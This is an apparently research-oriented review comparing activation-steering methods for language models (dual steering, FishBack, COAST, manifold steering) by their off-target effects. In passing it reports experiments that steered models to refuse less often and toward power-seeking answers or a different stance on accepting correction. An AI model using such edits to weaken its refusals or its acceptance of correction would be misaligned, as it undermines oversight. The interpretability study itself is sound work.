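| Off-target KL, nats | 0 | 0.30 | 0.0008 |
| Weighted rank change | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

The last three rows are the off-target measures that Park and colleagues use. The total probability of the pairs shows whether steering shifts probability to unrelated words. The off-target KL also detects changes among the unrelated words. The rank measure averages the change in 1/rank across items, weighted by their original probabilities. Here Euclidean steering raises "and" above the verb pair, while dual steering does not change the order.

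One can't simply choose t and solve for λ. Since w̄ is an average of unembedding vectors, it can't leave the region they span, and some values of t have no solution. Park and colleagues therefore follow the path in small steps:

1. Compute the output Fisher matrix H at the current activation.
2. Solve (H + αI)v = β, with α = 0.005.
3. Move a fixed distance along v and repeat with the new H.

H is based on only the 20,000 most probable tokens, out of a vocabulary of about 262,000. An iterative solver then finds v in about 20 rounds of matrix-vector products, without building or inverting H.

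### Where dual steering helped

The language experiments used Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, and more than 300 word pairs. The four concepts were changing a verb to the third person, to the "-ing" form or to the past tense, and changing English to French. Park and colleagues took test contexts from web text and kept only positions where the paired words dominate the prediction, a selection rule that Wang and colleagues later adopted.

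They also tested MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images. Its softmax runs over a collection of images instead of a vocabulary, so the image embeddings take the place of the unembedding vectors. The concepts included yellow to green for drawings of colored shapes, and carrot to broccoli for photographs.

Euclidean steering often caused side effects before it reached the target. After "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and", it moved a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to" before "maintains" and "operates" became likely. Dual steering moved the probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". When Euclidean steering moved the caption "a photo of one cat" towards dogs, the top image for a while showed both animals.

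In the main comparison, dual steering did better on all three off-target measures, but the probe used there puts Euclidean steering at a disadvantage. Park and colleagues built the probe by subtracting the mean w̄ of one group of contexts from that of another. The result has the units of an unembedding vector, so adding it to an activation is the type mismatch described earlier. People who steer models usually add a difference of mean activations, which is already an edit, so there is no mismatch.

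Park and colleagues also tested that vector. With it, Euclidean steering kept the total probability of the pairs nearly constant for several concepts, and the off-target KL stayed low. They still prefer dual steering because the ranking of the off-target items could shift a lot under Euclidean steering. But dual steering's advantage over this method, which is the one people actually use, is much smaller than the main comparison suggests.

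The reason for the good results has to do with the order of the two distributions. Moving λ along a fixed vector minimizes KL(new‖old) for a given change of w̄ along that vector. If the distribution factorizes,

KL(new‖old) = m · KL(concept) + KL(off-target),

where m is the total probability of the pairs *after* the edit. Draining probability from the pairs lowers the first term, so Euclidean steering tends to leak. When m happens to stay constant, this incentive disappears and Euclidean steering comes close to minimizing the off-target term.

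The theorem's first condition didn't strictly hold in the experiments. At the same probe score, activations edited by dual steering typically gave the concept a lower probability than natural activations did. The results in Gemma are therefore empirical findings that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

### FishBack at earlier layers

FishBack begins with a mean-difference probe on the final activation and carries it back to an earlier layer, where it becomes the gradient q. It computes the damped Fisher edit from q and the pullback metric G, applies it, and repeats this for 30 steps. Wang and colleagues recompute everything at each step in GPT-2 Small, but in the 8-billion-parameter models they compute the Jacobian once and reuse it, because recomputing it took about 30 times as long and gave worse results.

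They tested the same three verb changes as Park and colleagues, at four layers of GPT-2 Small and three layers each of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. For each concept, they used the same filter to select 50 contexts per layer, or 100 in Qwen3-8B.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods at the four shares of target forms described in the first section. A step rarely lands exactly on one of these targets, so they searched between the activations on either side of each target for the point that gave the right share. At that point, they divided the other method's off-target KL by FishBack's, and then they took the geometric mean of the ratios over the four targets. A ratio above 1 means that FishBack had the lower off-target KL.

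The most informative comparison replaces G with the identity matrix and keeps the rest of the procedure. The edit then follows q, so it is a norm-minimal edit taken in small steps. The table also compares FishBack with Contrastive Activation Addition, with vectors from a single pair of prompts, and with the best of five existing steering methods in each case. Each cell shows the median ratio, the range of the middle half of cases, and the share of cases in which FishBack did better. The GPT-2 Small figures pool all four layers, and the others pool the early and middle layers.

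| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity in place of G | 1.30 (1.03–1.82), 80.1% | 1.79 (0.90–5.13), 70.3% | 2.45 (1.38–4.84), 86.7% |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 1.42 (0.81–3.03), 68.7% | 2.22 (0.88–5.66), 69.0% | 1.77 (0.94–5.19), 71.3% |
| Single-pair vectors | 6.52 (2.32–30.89), 93.9% | 3.50 (1.63–10.98), 84.5% | 2.93 (1.38–8.47), 85.0% |
| Best method in each case | 1.25 (0.75–2.63), 63.5% | 1.64 (0.75–4.35), 64.3% | 1.49 (0.89–4.29), 66.9% |

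The shortest edit did more damage in most cases, which is direct evidence against the assumption that it disrupts the model least. In Llama-3-8B, however, it did less damage about 30% of the time, and the results varied so widely that the median is a poor guide to any single prompt.

The last row compares FishBack with the best of the five methods, chosen after their results were known. This makes the test harder than any a user would face, but FishBack still won about two-thirds of the time.

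In Qwen3-8B, Contrastive Activation Addition trailed FishBack by a smaller margin than the norm-minimal edit did. The two rows cover different cases, so we can't use them to rank Contrastive Activation Addition against the norm-minimal edit. But they are consistent with the earlier point that a difference of means can lie closer to the Fisher edit than q does.

At the deepest layers of the two larger models, FishBack's advantage over the norm-minimal edit was no longer significant in most comparisons. After correction for the number of tests, it was significant in 1 of 18 comparisons in Llama-3-8B and 2 of 18 in Qwen3-8B. At the deepest layer of GPT-2 Small, it was significant in all 18.

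### Why is the gain so much smaller than the limit?

At layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, the condition number κ of G is about 10⁸, so by the formula (κ + 1)²/(4κ), the output-based cost of the norm-minimal edit can be up to about 24 million times that of the Fisher edit. The median ratio measured in that model is 1.3.

The limit assumes that half of q's squared length lies along the direction that changes the output most and half along the direction that changes it least. A probe that tracks the output can't meet this assumption, at least for edits of practical size. Changing the concept's probability changes the output, so every edit that reaches the target must have at least the KL of that change. In the four-token model, this minimum is 0.70 nats. For another edit to have a million times less KL than the shortest edit, the shortest edit would need a KL of 700,000 nats, and the tokens that had been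 likely would need probabilities of around e⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The shortest edit's actual KL is 1.00 nats, so no edit that reaches the target can lower total KL by more than a factor of 1.43.

This floor doesn't apply to off-target KL, which excludes the intended change. In the same example, the off-target KL of Euclidean steering is more than 300 times that of dual steering. So the floor explains why the total cost can't fall by a factor of millions, but something else must keep the off-target ratios in the experiments so low.

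Wang and colleagues' off-target measure misses any probability that moves from the verbs to the other words as a group. That shift was one of the main faults of Euclidean steering in Park and colleagues' tests, so FishBack may prevent much damage that its own evaluation doesn't measure.

Damping also accounts for some of the difference, but it can't be the main reason. With α at the median positive eigenvalue, all directions in the half with the smallest eigenvalues get nearly the same weight. But in GPT-2 Small the eigenvalues fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions, so even with damping, the cost factors differ by up to about a million times.

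The size of the edits matters more. Some directions have little effect on the output, but only to second order. If a step's second-order effect is 10⁻⁸ nats and its higher-order effect is 0.01 nats, the total is about 0.01 nats, and reducing the second-order effect further wouldn't help. Bringing the target forms to 90% takes large steps, and at that size the directions responsible for the enormous condition number no longer have a negligible effect on the output.

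The gain was also modest in a test that removed most of these complications, so large steps aren't the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues built small artificial softmax models in which they could compute the edit with the lowest exact KL, and they required a score change of only 0.1. The Fisher direction had a median cosine of at least 0.997 with the best direction, but the norm-minimal edit's total KL was typically only 1.82 times as high. Typical probes seem to lie far from the worst case, even when the metric is exact and the method solves the problem almost perfectly.

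### The fixed step along the probe

FishBack also alters the edit it solves for before applying it. It fixes the cosine between the edit and q at 0.3 in GPT-2 Small and 0.5 in the larger models. This ensures that each step moves the concept, but it resizes the part of the edit perpendicular to q, the part that protects the rest of the output.

Let s be the applied size of the perpendicular part divided by its solved size, for the same change in score. The norm-minimal edit has s = 0 and the solved edit has s = 1. By the identity for the extra cost of an edit, which an earlier section gave,

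extra cost at s = (s − 1)² × extra cost of the norm-minimal edit,

if the cost includes the damping penalty. At s = 2 the correction is so large that the edit costs as much as the norm-minimal one, and beyond that it costs more. For s between 0 and 2, the advantage can't exceed 1/(s − 1)².

Wang and colleagues report the median cosine between q and the solved edit at each layer, which is enough to work out a typical s. The last column counts the comparisons, across all concepts and competing methods, in which FishBack had a significant advantage.

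| Model and layer | Solved cosine | Applied cosine | s | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 3 | 0.13 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 10 of 16 |
| GPT-2 Small, 6 | 0.19 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 14 of 16 |
| GPT-2 Small, 9 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 16 of 18 |
| GPT-2 Small, 11 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 18 of 18 |
| Llama-3-8B, 8 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 15 of 17 |
| Llama-3-8B, 16 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 10 of 18 |
| Llama-3-8B, 24 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 of 18 |
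| Qwen3-8B, 6 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 15 of 18 |
| Qwen3-8B, 18 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 18 of 18 |
| Qwen3-8B, 27 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 2 of 18 |

At layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, FishBack applies less than half of the solved correction, which limits its advantage in damped cost to about 2.9, however unequal the eigenvalues of G are. At layer 11, it applies too much, and the limit is about 2.8.

The table also suggests that the advantage disappears in the deepest layers of the larger models because the correction becomes too large there. In Llama-3-8B, the solved edit moved closer to q between layers 16 and 24, but the cosine stayed at 0.5. The correction at layer 24 was therefore more than twice as large as it should have been, and on this calculation the applied edit has a higher output-based cost than the norm-minimal edit. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the lost advantage to G's eigenvalues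 becoming less unequal, which lowers the limit on the gain. But the condition number was about 4,000 at layer 16 and 3,900 at layer 24, so the limit was close to 1,000 at both.

This calculation is rough because it uses medians and assumes small steps. Without the damping penalty, the break-even point lies somewhat above 2. The calculation also predicts a tie at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, where FishBack won clearly. The idea is easy to test by keeping the solved cosine wherever it is already above 0.5 and checking whether the advantage returns.

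Wang and colleagues offer other evidence for their explanation. At the deepest layers of the larger models, FishBack's gain across cases had a rank correlation of 0.50 or 0.62 with a measure of how much of the concept's direction H retains, which suggests that the probe's position matters. But at layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, the correlation was −0.41 over 28 cases, and they have no explanation for that.

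The fixed cosine also complicates Wang and colleagues' test of whether the Jacobian is needed. They used H, the metric behind dual steering, at earlier layers without carrying it back through the Jacobian. In GPT-2 Small this raised the off-target KL by median factors of 1.35 to 2.72 compared with FishBack, and at three of the four layers the identity matrix did better than H. But the H-based edit was nearly parallel to q at most layers, so fixing the cosine made its small correction three to five times too large at nine of the ten layers in the three models. The best evidence in the experiment that the Jacobian matters comes from the remaining layer, layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, where the correction was close to its solved size and H still caused 2.6 times as much off-target KL as G.

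### How much do these tests establish?

Both sets of language experiments use concepts that can be written as a list of word pairs, at positions where the next word is almost certain to come from that list. Such positions are rare. For the third-person concept in GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues scanned 165,925 pieces of text to find 500 suitable contexts, and used 50 of them.

They argue that testing more concepts couldn't strengthen or weaken the result, because the norm-minimal edit can never have a lower second-order cost than the Fisher edit. That is true of second-order cost, but the experiments measure off-target change after large edits. The norm-minimal edit caused less off-target change than the Fisher edit in 13% to 30% of cases, and testing other kinds of concept could easily shift that share.

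The comparisons also leave out every case in which either method missed the target. This matters most in Qwen3-8B, where the norm-minimal edit reached 23% to 36% of the targets, depending on the layer, and FishBack reached 68% to 75%. The median of 2.45 comes from 165 of the 600 cases at the two layers. The omitted cases might have favored FishBack even more, since the norm-minimal edit failed on most of them, but the ratios can't be used to check this.

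Wang and colleagues think that the norm-minimal edit moved too slowly along the concept in this model. This seems unlikely, because the probe score by definition rises fastest per unit of length along q, and they tuned the step size separately for each method. More likely, the score kept rising while the share of target forms did not. If so, the probe score predicted Qwen3-8B's output poorly, and some of the difference between the methods may reflect how each performs with a bad probe.

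Another weakness is that FishBack minimizes a next-token KL divergence and is then evaluated on a closely related one, so we would expect it to do well. Neither paper reports benchmark scores or the quality of longer generated text, which are closer to what users would notice.

The edits also require a lot of computation. The Llama-3-8B experiments took 10.8 GPU-hours for 450 cases, or about 86 seconds per case, and each case covers only one token position. Dual steering needs no Jacobian, but it still solves a large linear system at every step.

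No other group appears to have replicated either result. The closest work is on related methods, and its results are mixed. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) treats straight-line steering and steering by a pulled-back output metric as two choices of geometry for the same space. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to approximate such a metric because computing it exactly took too much computation. They used the approximation to move Llama-3.1-8B from one answer to another in arithmetic with weekdays, months, letters and ages.

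The edits produced the intended answer in all four tasks. Along the way, the model's predictions stayed closer to its natural ones than under the baseline methods for weekdays (by a factor of 12) and months (by a factor of 2.4), but strayed further for letters and ages. Letters and ages also had the most possible answers, 22 and 91, compared with 7 for weekdays and 12 for months. An approximate metric may have caused these two failures, so they are only weak evidence against the exact metric, but they show that the advantage can reverse outside the simplest cases.

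Broader behaviors are harder to test, and few experiments have tried. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, used a Fisher penalty at the final layer on preference and coding tasks, but they didn't compare it with a Euclidean penalty at the same level of reward. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on their 15 measures, but didn't include dual steering or FishBack. In their tests, no activation-steering method expressed the target concept more strongly than a well-written prompt did without also causing more side effects overall.

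Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, show what a broader test could look like. They steered three models with difference-of-means vectors, one behavior at a time, and had another language model rate the responses from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviors. Steering one behavior significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Cosine similarity between steering vectors predicted these effects poorly, and even the best of several variants explained at most 23% of their variation.

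One pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variance in side effects in all three models. The verb-form experiments could hardly have detected it, since they measured one token in contexts where a verb was almost certain to come next. Applying the same ratings to the Fisher edit and the norm-minimal edit, with both changing the steered behavior equally, would be a much better test of whether output-based costs reduce the side effects users see.

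## Should an edit stay close to activations the model normally produces?

The Fisher edit rests on the idea that an edit is harmless if it barely changes the model's predictions. Many researchers explain the damage from steering differently. A model's later layers have only processed activations that its earlier layers produce, so an edit that moves an activation outside that range gives them an input that training didn't prepare them for. On this view, we should judge an edit by how close the edited activation is to typical ones. *Why Steering Works* (2026) proposes a model of steering in which capability falls as the activation moves away from the typical set. But the paper assumes this relationship, so its model of steering isn't evidence for it.

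### Measuring distance from typical activations

The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance. If ordinary activations have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the distance of an activation h from the mean is

√((h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)).

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the mean in standard deviations instead of units of length. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero and standard deviations 2 and 1. The activations (4, 0) and (0, 4) have the same norm, but the first is two standard deviations from the mean and the second is four. When coordinates are correlated, a point that breaks their usual relationship has a large distance even if each coordinate is ordinary by itself.

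Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, use this distance to decide how strongly to steer. They collect activations from prompts on which the model already shows the target behavior and find the distance that 95% of them fall within. For each new token, they then add the largest multiple of a difference-of-means vector that keeps the activation within that limit. If no multiple does, they use the one that brings the activation closest to it.

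With the Mahalanobis limit, the average score for steering success ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 across six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The better of two fixed strengths of Contrastive Activation Addition scored lower in every model, between 0.02 and 0.43. The limited method also adjusts the strength for each token, so this comparison can't show how much of the benefit comes from the limit itself. Vogels and colleagues compute the distance only within the directions of highest variance, because distances are hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions. This leaves out the low-variance directions, where the full Mahalanobis distance would penalize an edit most.

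Activations can also be abnormal because they are too close to the mean. If activations are normally distributed in D dimensions, their squared Mahalanobis distances average D, with a standard deviation of √(2D), so when D is large, almost none lie near the mean. *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that steering models that generate protein sequences pulled activations closer to the mean than natural ones. Its remedy is to discard finished sequences whose squared distance is below 1,229, one standard deviation under the expected 1,280.

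Distance from the mean is therefore a poor quantity to minimize when choosing an edit. The activation closest to the mean with a given probe score is the same for every prompt, so minimizing this distance would erase everything else the original activation contained. It is better to minimize the Mahalanobis length of the edit itself, whose square is δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. Replacing G with Σ⁻¹ in the formula for the Fisher edit shows that the shortest edit by this measure that produces a given change in the score of a probe q points along Σq.

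This gives an argument for difference-of-means vectors. If two groups of activations are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ and their means differ by d, the best linear probe for separating them is Σ⁻¹d. Of the edits that change this probe's output by a given amount, the one with the smallest Mahalanobis length points along ΣΣ⁻¹d, which equals d.

### COAST

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, by Nguyen and colleagues, also uses the statistics of ordinary activations, but in a different way. Its method, COAST, treats an activation as a collection of features, each of which has a direction f and a strength fᵀh. Changing h to x changes that strength by fᵀ(x − h). The average squared change over all the features is

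(x − h)ᵀE[ffᵀ](x − h),

which the paper calls collateral damage.

Nobody has a full list of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues replace E[ffᵀ] with S = E[hhᵀ], the second-moment matrix of activations on ordinary text. Their reasoning is that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, so S gives more weight to features that occur often or strongly. (If the activations have mean zero, S is the covariance matrix.)

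COAST scales h to length 1 and minimizes the damage among all x of length 1 that have a chosen cosine γ with the steering direction. These points form a sphere of radius √(1 − γ²). The search starts at the point that spherical interpolation would choose and moves along the sphere to reduce the damage. If S is a multiple of the identity, the starting point already minimizes the damage, so comparing COAST with spherical interpolation shows what the weighting adds.

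The next table shows that comparison, with accuracy averaged over steering angles from 0 to 180 degrees on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. It lists grade-school mathematics separately.

| Model | All six, spherical | All six, COAST | Mathematics, spherical | Mathematics, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 65.95% | 65.70% | 67.65% | 68.80% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60.10% | 60.43% | 60.29% | 62.57% |
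| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 71.41% | 71.39% | 61.74% | 62.03% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 71.88% | 72.17% | 83.39% | 85.21% |

The tests steered four models to refuse less often, and COAST succeeded slightly more often than spherical interpolation in three of them. At equal steering success, COAST kept up to 20% more accuracy than vector addition. But spherical interpolation nearly matched COAST without using S, so the weighting probably explains little of that advantage. The exception is mathematics, where COAST did better than spherical interpolation in all four models.

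Nguyen and colleagues suggest that spherical interpolation sometimes wins because COAST's search takes steps that are too large where the damage is nearly the same in all directions. Near-ties would also result if S were a poor guide to damage.

They tested that guide on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by steering at several strengths with vector addition and COAST. On all six benchmarks, the correlation between the damage measure and accuracy was stronger than −0.9. But a stronger edit raises the damage score and lowers accuracy whatever the weighting, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Squared Euclidean length also grows with strength and might correlate with accuracy just as well. A more informative test would compare edits of equal length that have different damage scores.

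### Opposite advice from the same data

COAST penalizes movement along high-variance directions more than movement along low-variance ones, and Mahalanobis length does the opposite. In the example with variances 4 and 1, suppose the probe is (1, 1) and the edit has to raise its score by 5. The table applies both penalties to this problem.

| Edit chosen to minimize | Edit | Euclidean length | Squared Mahalanobis length | COAST damage |
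|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | (2.5, 2.5) | 3.5 | 7.8 | 31 |
| Mahalanobis length | (4, 1) | 4.1 | 5 | 65 |
| COAST damage | (1, 4) | 4.1 | 16 | 20 |

Each of the two data-based methods does worse than the norm-minimal edit when judged by the other's standard, so it isn't enough to say that an edit should respect the statistics of activations.

The two measures are based on different assumptions about how an edit causes damage. For Mahalanobis length, the assumption is that the damage comes from giving later layers unfamiliar inputs. Activations vary a lot along the first coordinate, so later layers have learned to handle large steps there, but a step of 4 along the second coordinate gives them an input they haven't learned to handle. For COAST, the assumption is that the damage comes from overwriting information. If activations vary a lot along a direction, the model probably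 stores information there, and a large step replaces it.

Both kinds of damage could occur. A step along a high-variance direction might produce an activation that is normal for a different sentence, and the model would then write fluently about the wrong thing. Benchmarks and off-target KL would detect that, but a fluency check might not.

Experiments described in earlier sections favor COAST's ordering. Lee and Heimersheim found that noise with the covariance of real activations did more damage in GPT-2 Small than isotropic noise of the same Euclidean length, and Aparin and Gaintseva found high-variance rotations more disruptive than random ones. If Mahalanobis length correctly measured disruption, the covariance-matched noise would have done less damage than the isotropic noise. In the two-coordinate example, its squared Mahalanobis length would average 0.4 per unit of squared Euclidean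 length, compared with 0.625 for isotropic noise.

But COAST may penalize steps in high-variance directions too heavily. Its penalty is proportional to the variance in the step's direction, which can differ between directions by orders of magnitude. In Aparin and Gaintseva's test, steps in high-variance directions raised perplexity only about 1.5 to 3 times as much as steps in random ones. The best variance-based weighting may therefore lie between Euclidean length and COAST.

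COAST's derivation also has a gap, which is the type mismatch described earlier. The strength fᵀh treats f as a probe, but S comes from activations, which are what probes measure. Storing a coordinate at ten times its size would multiply the COAST damage in that coordinate by 10,000 for the same change to the model's computation, but would leave Mahalanobis length unchanged. The mismatch matters even in the residual stream, because how much activations vary along a direction needn't match how strongly later layers respond to it.

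Choosing the features that the model uses to predict the next token avoids the mismatch. For each token y, let f be Jᵀ(w(y) − w̄), which gives the rate at which that token's logit changes relative to the average logit. Weighting each feature by its token's probability makes E[ffᵀ] equal to G. COAST's definition of damage therefore leads to the pullback Fisher metric if one counts only features that affect the next token, and S can replace that metric if one wants to include other features.

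One could test the two weightings by computing the smallest edit under each for the same prompts and targets, then comparing off-target KL, benchmark scores and the quality of longer responses. Nguyen and colleagues' baselines don't include an edit based on Σ⁻¹. Comparing Σ with G at the same layer would take less compute. If the directions the output is most sensitive to are mostly high-variance ones, COAST's ordering is the better approximation.

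### Following a curve instead of a straight line

A covariance matrix describes typical activations as an ellipsoid, but some sets of activations are curved. When Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, its average activations for the seven answers form a loop in calendar order. A straight line from Monday to Thursday crosses the middle of the loop, where the model's activations don't normally lie.

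*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, by Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, compares moving activations along a curve with moving them in a straight line. The experimenters averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, using the 64 directions of highest variance. They then moved the last token's activation from one average to another through 50 points by each route.

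At each of the 50 points, they measured how far the model's prediction was from a second curve, fitted to its ordinary predictions for the same task. The table gives the sum of these distances. The last two columns show how well the distance between two activations, measured in a straight line or along the activation curve, correlates with the distance between the corresponding predictions along the prediction curve.

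| Task | Deviation, straight | Deviation, curved | Correlation, straight | Correlation, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

The curved path is longer than the straight one, but it kept predictions about 2.8 times closer to normal on average. On a perfect circle, the path halfway around is 57% longer than the straight line across, and its midpoint is 41% farther from the start than the line's midpoint. So at intermediate points, the shorter edit produced less natural predictions.

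However, the two paths end at essentially the same place, so their shape doesn't matter when someone moves the activation there in one step to make the model answer Thursday. The result applies to partial edits, which are common because people choose a steering strength.

The comparison also favors the curved path because straight steering replaced the whole activation, while curved steering replaced only its components in the 64 fitted directions and kept the rest of the prompt's original activation. Some of straight steering's extra deviation may come from discarding that information.

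It is also debatable whether following the calendar is less disruptive. Along the curve, probability moves from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, it tends to jump between nonadjacent days. Under Park and colleagues' definition of off-target change for word pairs, moving probability directly from Monday to Thursday is ideal, and raising Tuesday's probability on the way is a side effect. The clearer problem with the straight path is that, near its midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day.

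A test on a grid avoids this ambiguity. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid, and the model learned which words were neighbors from long random walks over the grid. Steering along a fitted surface changed the row of the predictions while barely changing the column, and it could also change the column while keeping the row. Steering in a straight line made the predictions jump between the endpoints.

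Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, give an example in which the side effect is a single number. They prompted Llama-3.2-1B with integers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the model's activations traced a curve as the mean went from 300 to 700.

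They then steered last-layer activations from a mean of 300 towards 700. Halfway along the straight line, the predictions were centered near 500 but much more spread out than at either end. A path fitted to the curve kept the standard deviation near 100. The edit was meant to change the mean, so the extra spread is an off-target change.

If the logits at both ends exactly matched the logarithms of the two normal distributions, averaging them would give a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same standard deviation of 100, so averaging alone doesn't explain the widening. The model's logits are probably inaccurate far from the mean. Near 700, for instance, the first distribution's probabilities are so small that they are hard to learn precisely.

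The spread also doesn't prove that the straight path leaves the range of normal activations. Sarfati and colleagues also gave the model a sequence whose mean suddenly changed from 300 to 700. Its predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The model produces wide predictions without steering when the evidence conflicts, so straight steering may pass through similar states.

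The evidence that curved steps help is less convincing for broader behaviors. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) map activations to a space of polynomial features, take a straight step there and convert the result back to an activation, so the overall step is curved. They tested two small models on multiple-choice questions about behavior and on open-ended writing in a given tone. The table shows the increases in the target answer's probability, in percentage points, and in a judge model's rating of tone, out of 100.

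| Target | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Llama-3.2-1B, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking answers | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Accepting correction | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Humor | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |

Curved steering had a larger effect than straight steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice results, but straight steering had the larger effect on three of the four tones in Llama. These scores measure how far each method moved the behavior, so they don't show which method is less disruptive.

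Raval and colleagues also report that paths along the learned surface are often much longer than straight lines, which they take as evidence of curvature. But they divide a path length measured in activation space by a straight-line distance measured in the compressed space of an autoencoder. If the autoencoder halved every distance, this ratio would be 2 even for flat data, so it doesn't measure how much longer the curved path is.

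Straight edits can also produce atypical activations when the typical ones form separate clusters. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how one shared vector can move every activation into the gap between two clusters, while a local method moves each activation to the nearer cluster.

### When typical activations and typical outputs disagree

Wurgaft and colleagues describe curved steering with a metric that multiplies squared Euclidean length by a number that is small where activations are common and large where they are rare. At any one activation, this metric weights all directions equally, so the small edit that is shortest under it is still the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. The metric changes only longer paths, which bend to stay where activations are common. Under the pullback metric, by contrast, the length of even the smallest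 step depends on its direction.

They argue that the two metrics nevertheless lead to similar paths. To test this, they looked for activations that would make the model's predictions follow the ordinary curve of predictions, without requiring the activations to follow theirs. The paths they found resembled the activation curve, with R² between 0.47 and 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. (An R² of 1 would mean that the path lay exactly on the curve.)

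The search was too restricted to show that natural predictions require natural activations. It could change activations only along the 32 directions of highest variance, and on three of the four tasks it penalized norms that differed from those expected between the endpoints. The experimenters added this penalty to discourage shortcuts through activations with large norms, which suggests that unusual activations can also produce the right predictions.

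The two views disagree most about edits along the null directions of G, where the quadratic formula gives zero disruption. Such an edit can move an activation far from those the model normally produces. A small edit of this kind is harmless if only the next-token distribution matters, but if unfamiliar activations cause the damage, harm should increase with distance from normal activations even while the formula stays at zero.

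For moderate steps, the evidence favors the output-based view. In Mudarisov and colleagues' tests, perturbations outside the sensitive directions did far less damage. Braun and colleagues' end-to-end autoencoders raised the loss only slightly, even though they left activations far from normal. For longer steps, the concern about unfamiliar activations has some support, because Lee and Heimersheim found that the errors of such autoencoders became disruptive quite suddenly.

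An edit can also be harmless on the prompts where someone tests it and harmful elsewhere. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) constructs a small circuit where this happens. Adding a difference of means changes the circuit's answer from B to A, as intended, but does so by activating a unit that no natural input activates. A separate context value can push the answer to C. The threshold for this is at least 1.25 without the edit, but a value of 0.75 is enough with it. Testing the edit only at low context values would miss this side effect.

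The circuit shows that such hidden effects are possible, but not that they are common in language models. Grant and colleagues found a related pattern in small networks trained on artificial data, when they learned how to edit a feature on one group of classes and applied the same method to another. The farther the edited activations had been from natural ones during training, the less accurate the edits were on the new classes. This distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy.

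A similar test in a language model could find null directions of G on one set of prompts, then compare two kinds of equally long edits along them: those that stay within the typical range and those that leave it. If only the outputs matter, both kinds should be harmless on those prompts, and G computed on other prompts should predict any harm there. If unfamiliarity matters separately, edits that leave the typical range should do more harm even where G is equally small for both.

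## How far can a local, next-token measure be trusted?

The formula ½δᵀGδ approximates KL divergence well only for small edits, and it covers a single next-token prediction. Steering often uses large edits and affects whole responses. Even the exact KL divergence measures changes in probability regardless of what the words mean. Any of these limitations can change which edit looks least disruptive.

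### Large edits in the three-token model

In the three-token model, the norm-minimal edit was about 25 times as disruptive as the Fisher edit for very small changes in the score, and about 17 times as disruptive for a change of 1. The next table uses a change of 5, which multiplies the ratio of the third token's probability to the second's by about 148. The starting probabilities are again 0.495, 0.495 and 0.010.

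| | Edit | Length | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Predicted KL, nats | Actual KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-minimal | (2.50, 2.50) | 3.54 | 0.974 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 3.12 | 1.80 |
| Fisher, one step | (0.05, 4.95) | 4.95 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.588 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Fisher, five steps | (0.51, 4.49) | 4.52 | 0.408 | 0.148 | 0.444 | – | 0.66 |
| Exact minimum of KL | (0.68, 4.32) | 4.37 | 0.495 | 0.126 | 0.379 | – | 0.64 |

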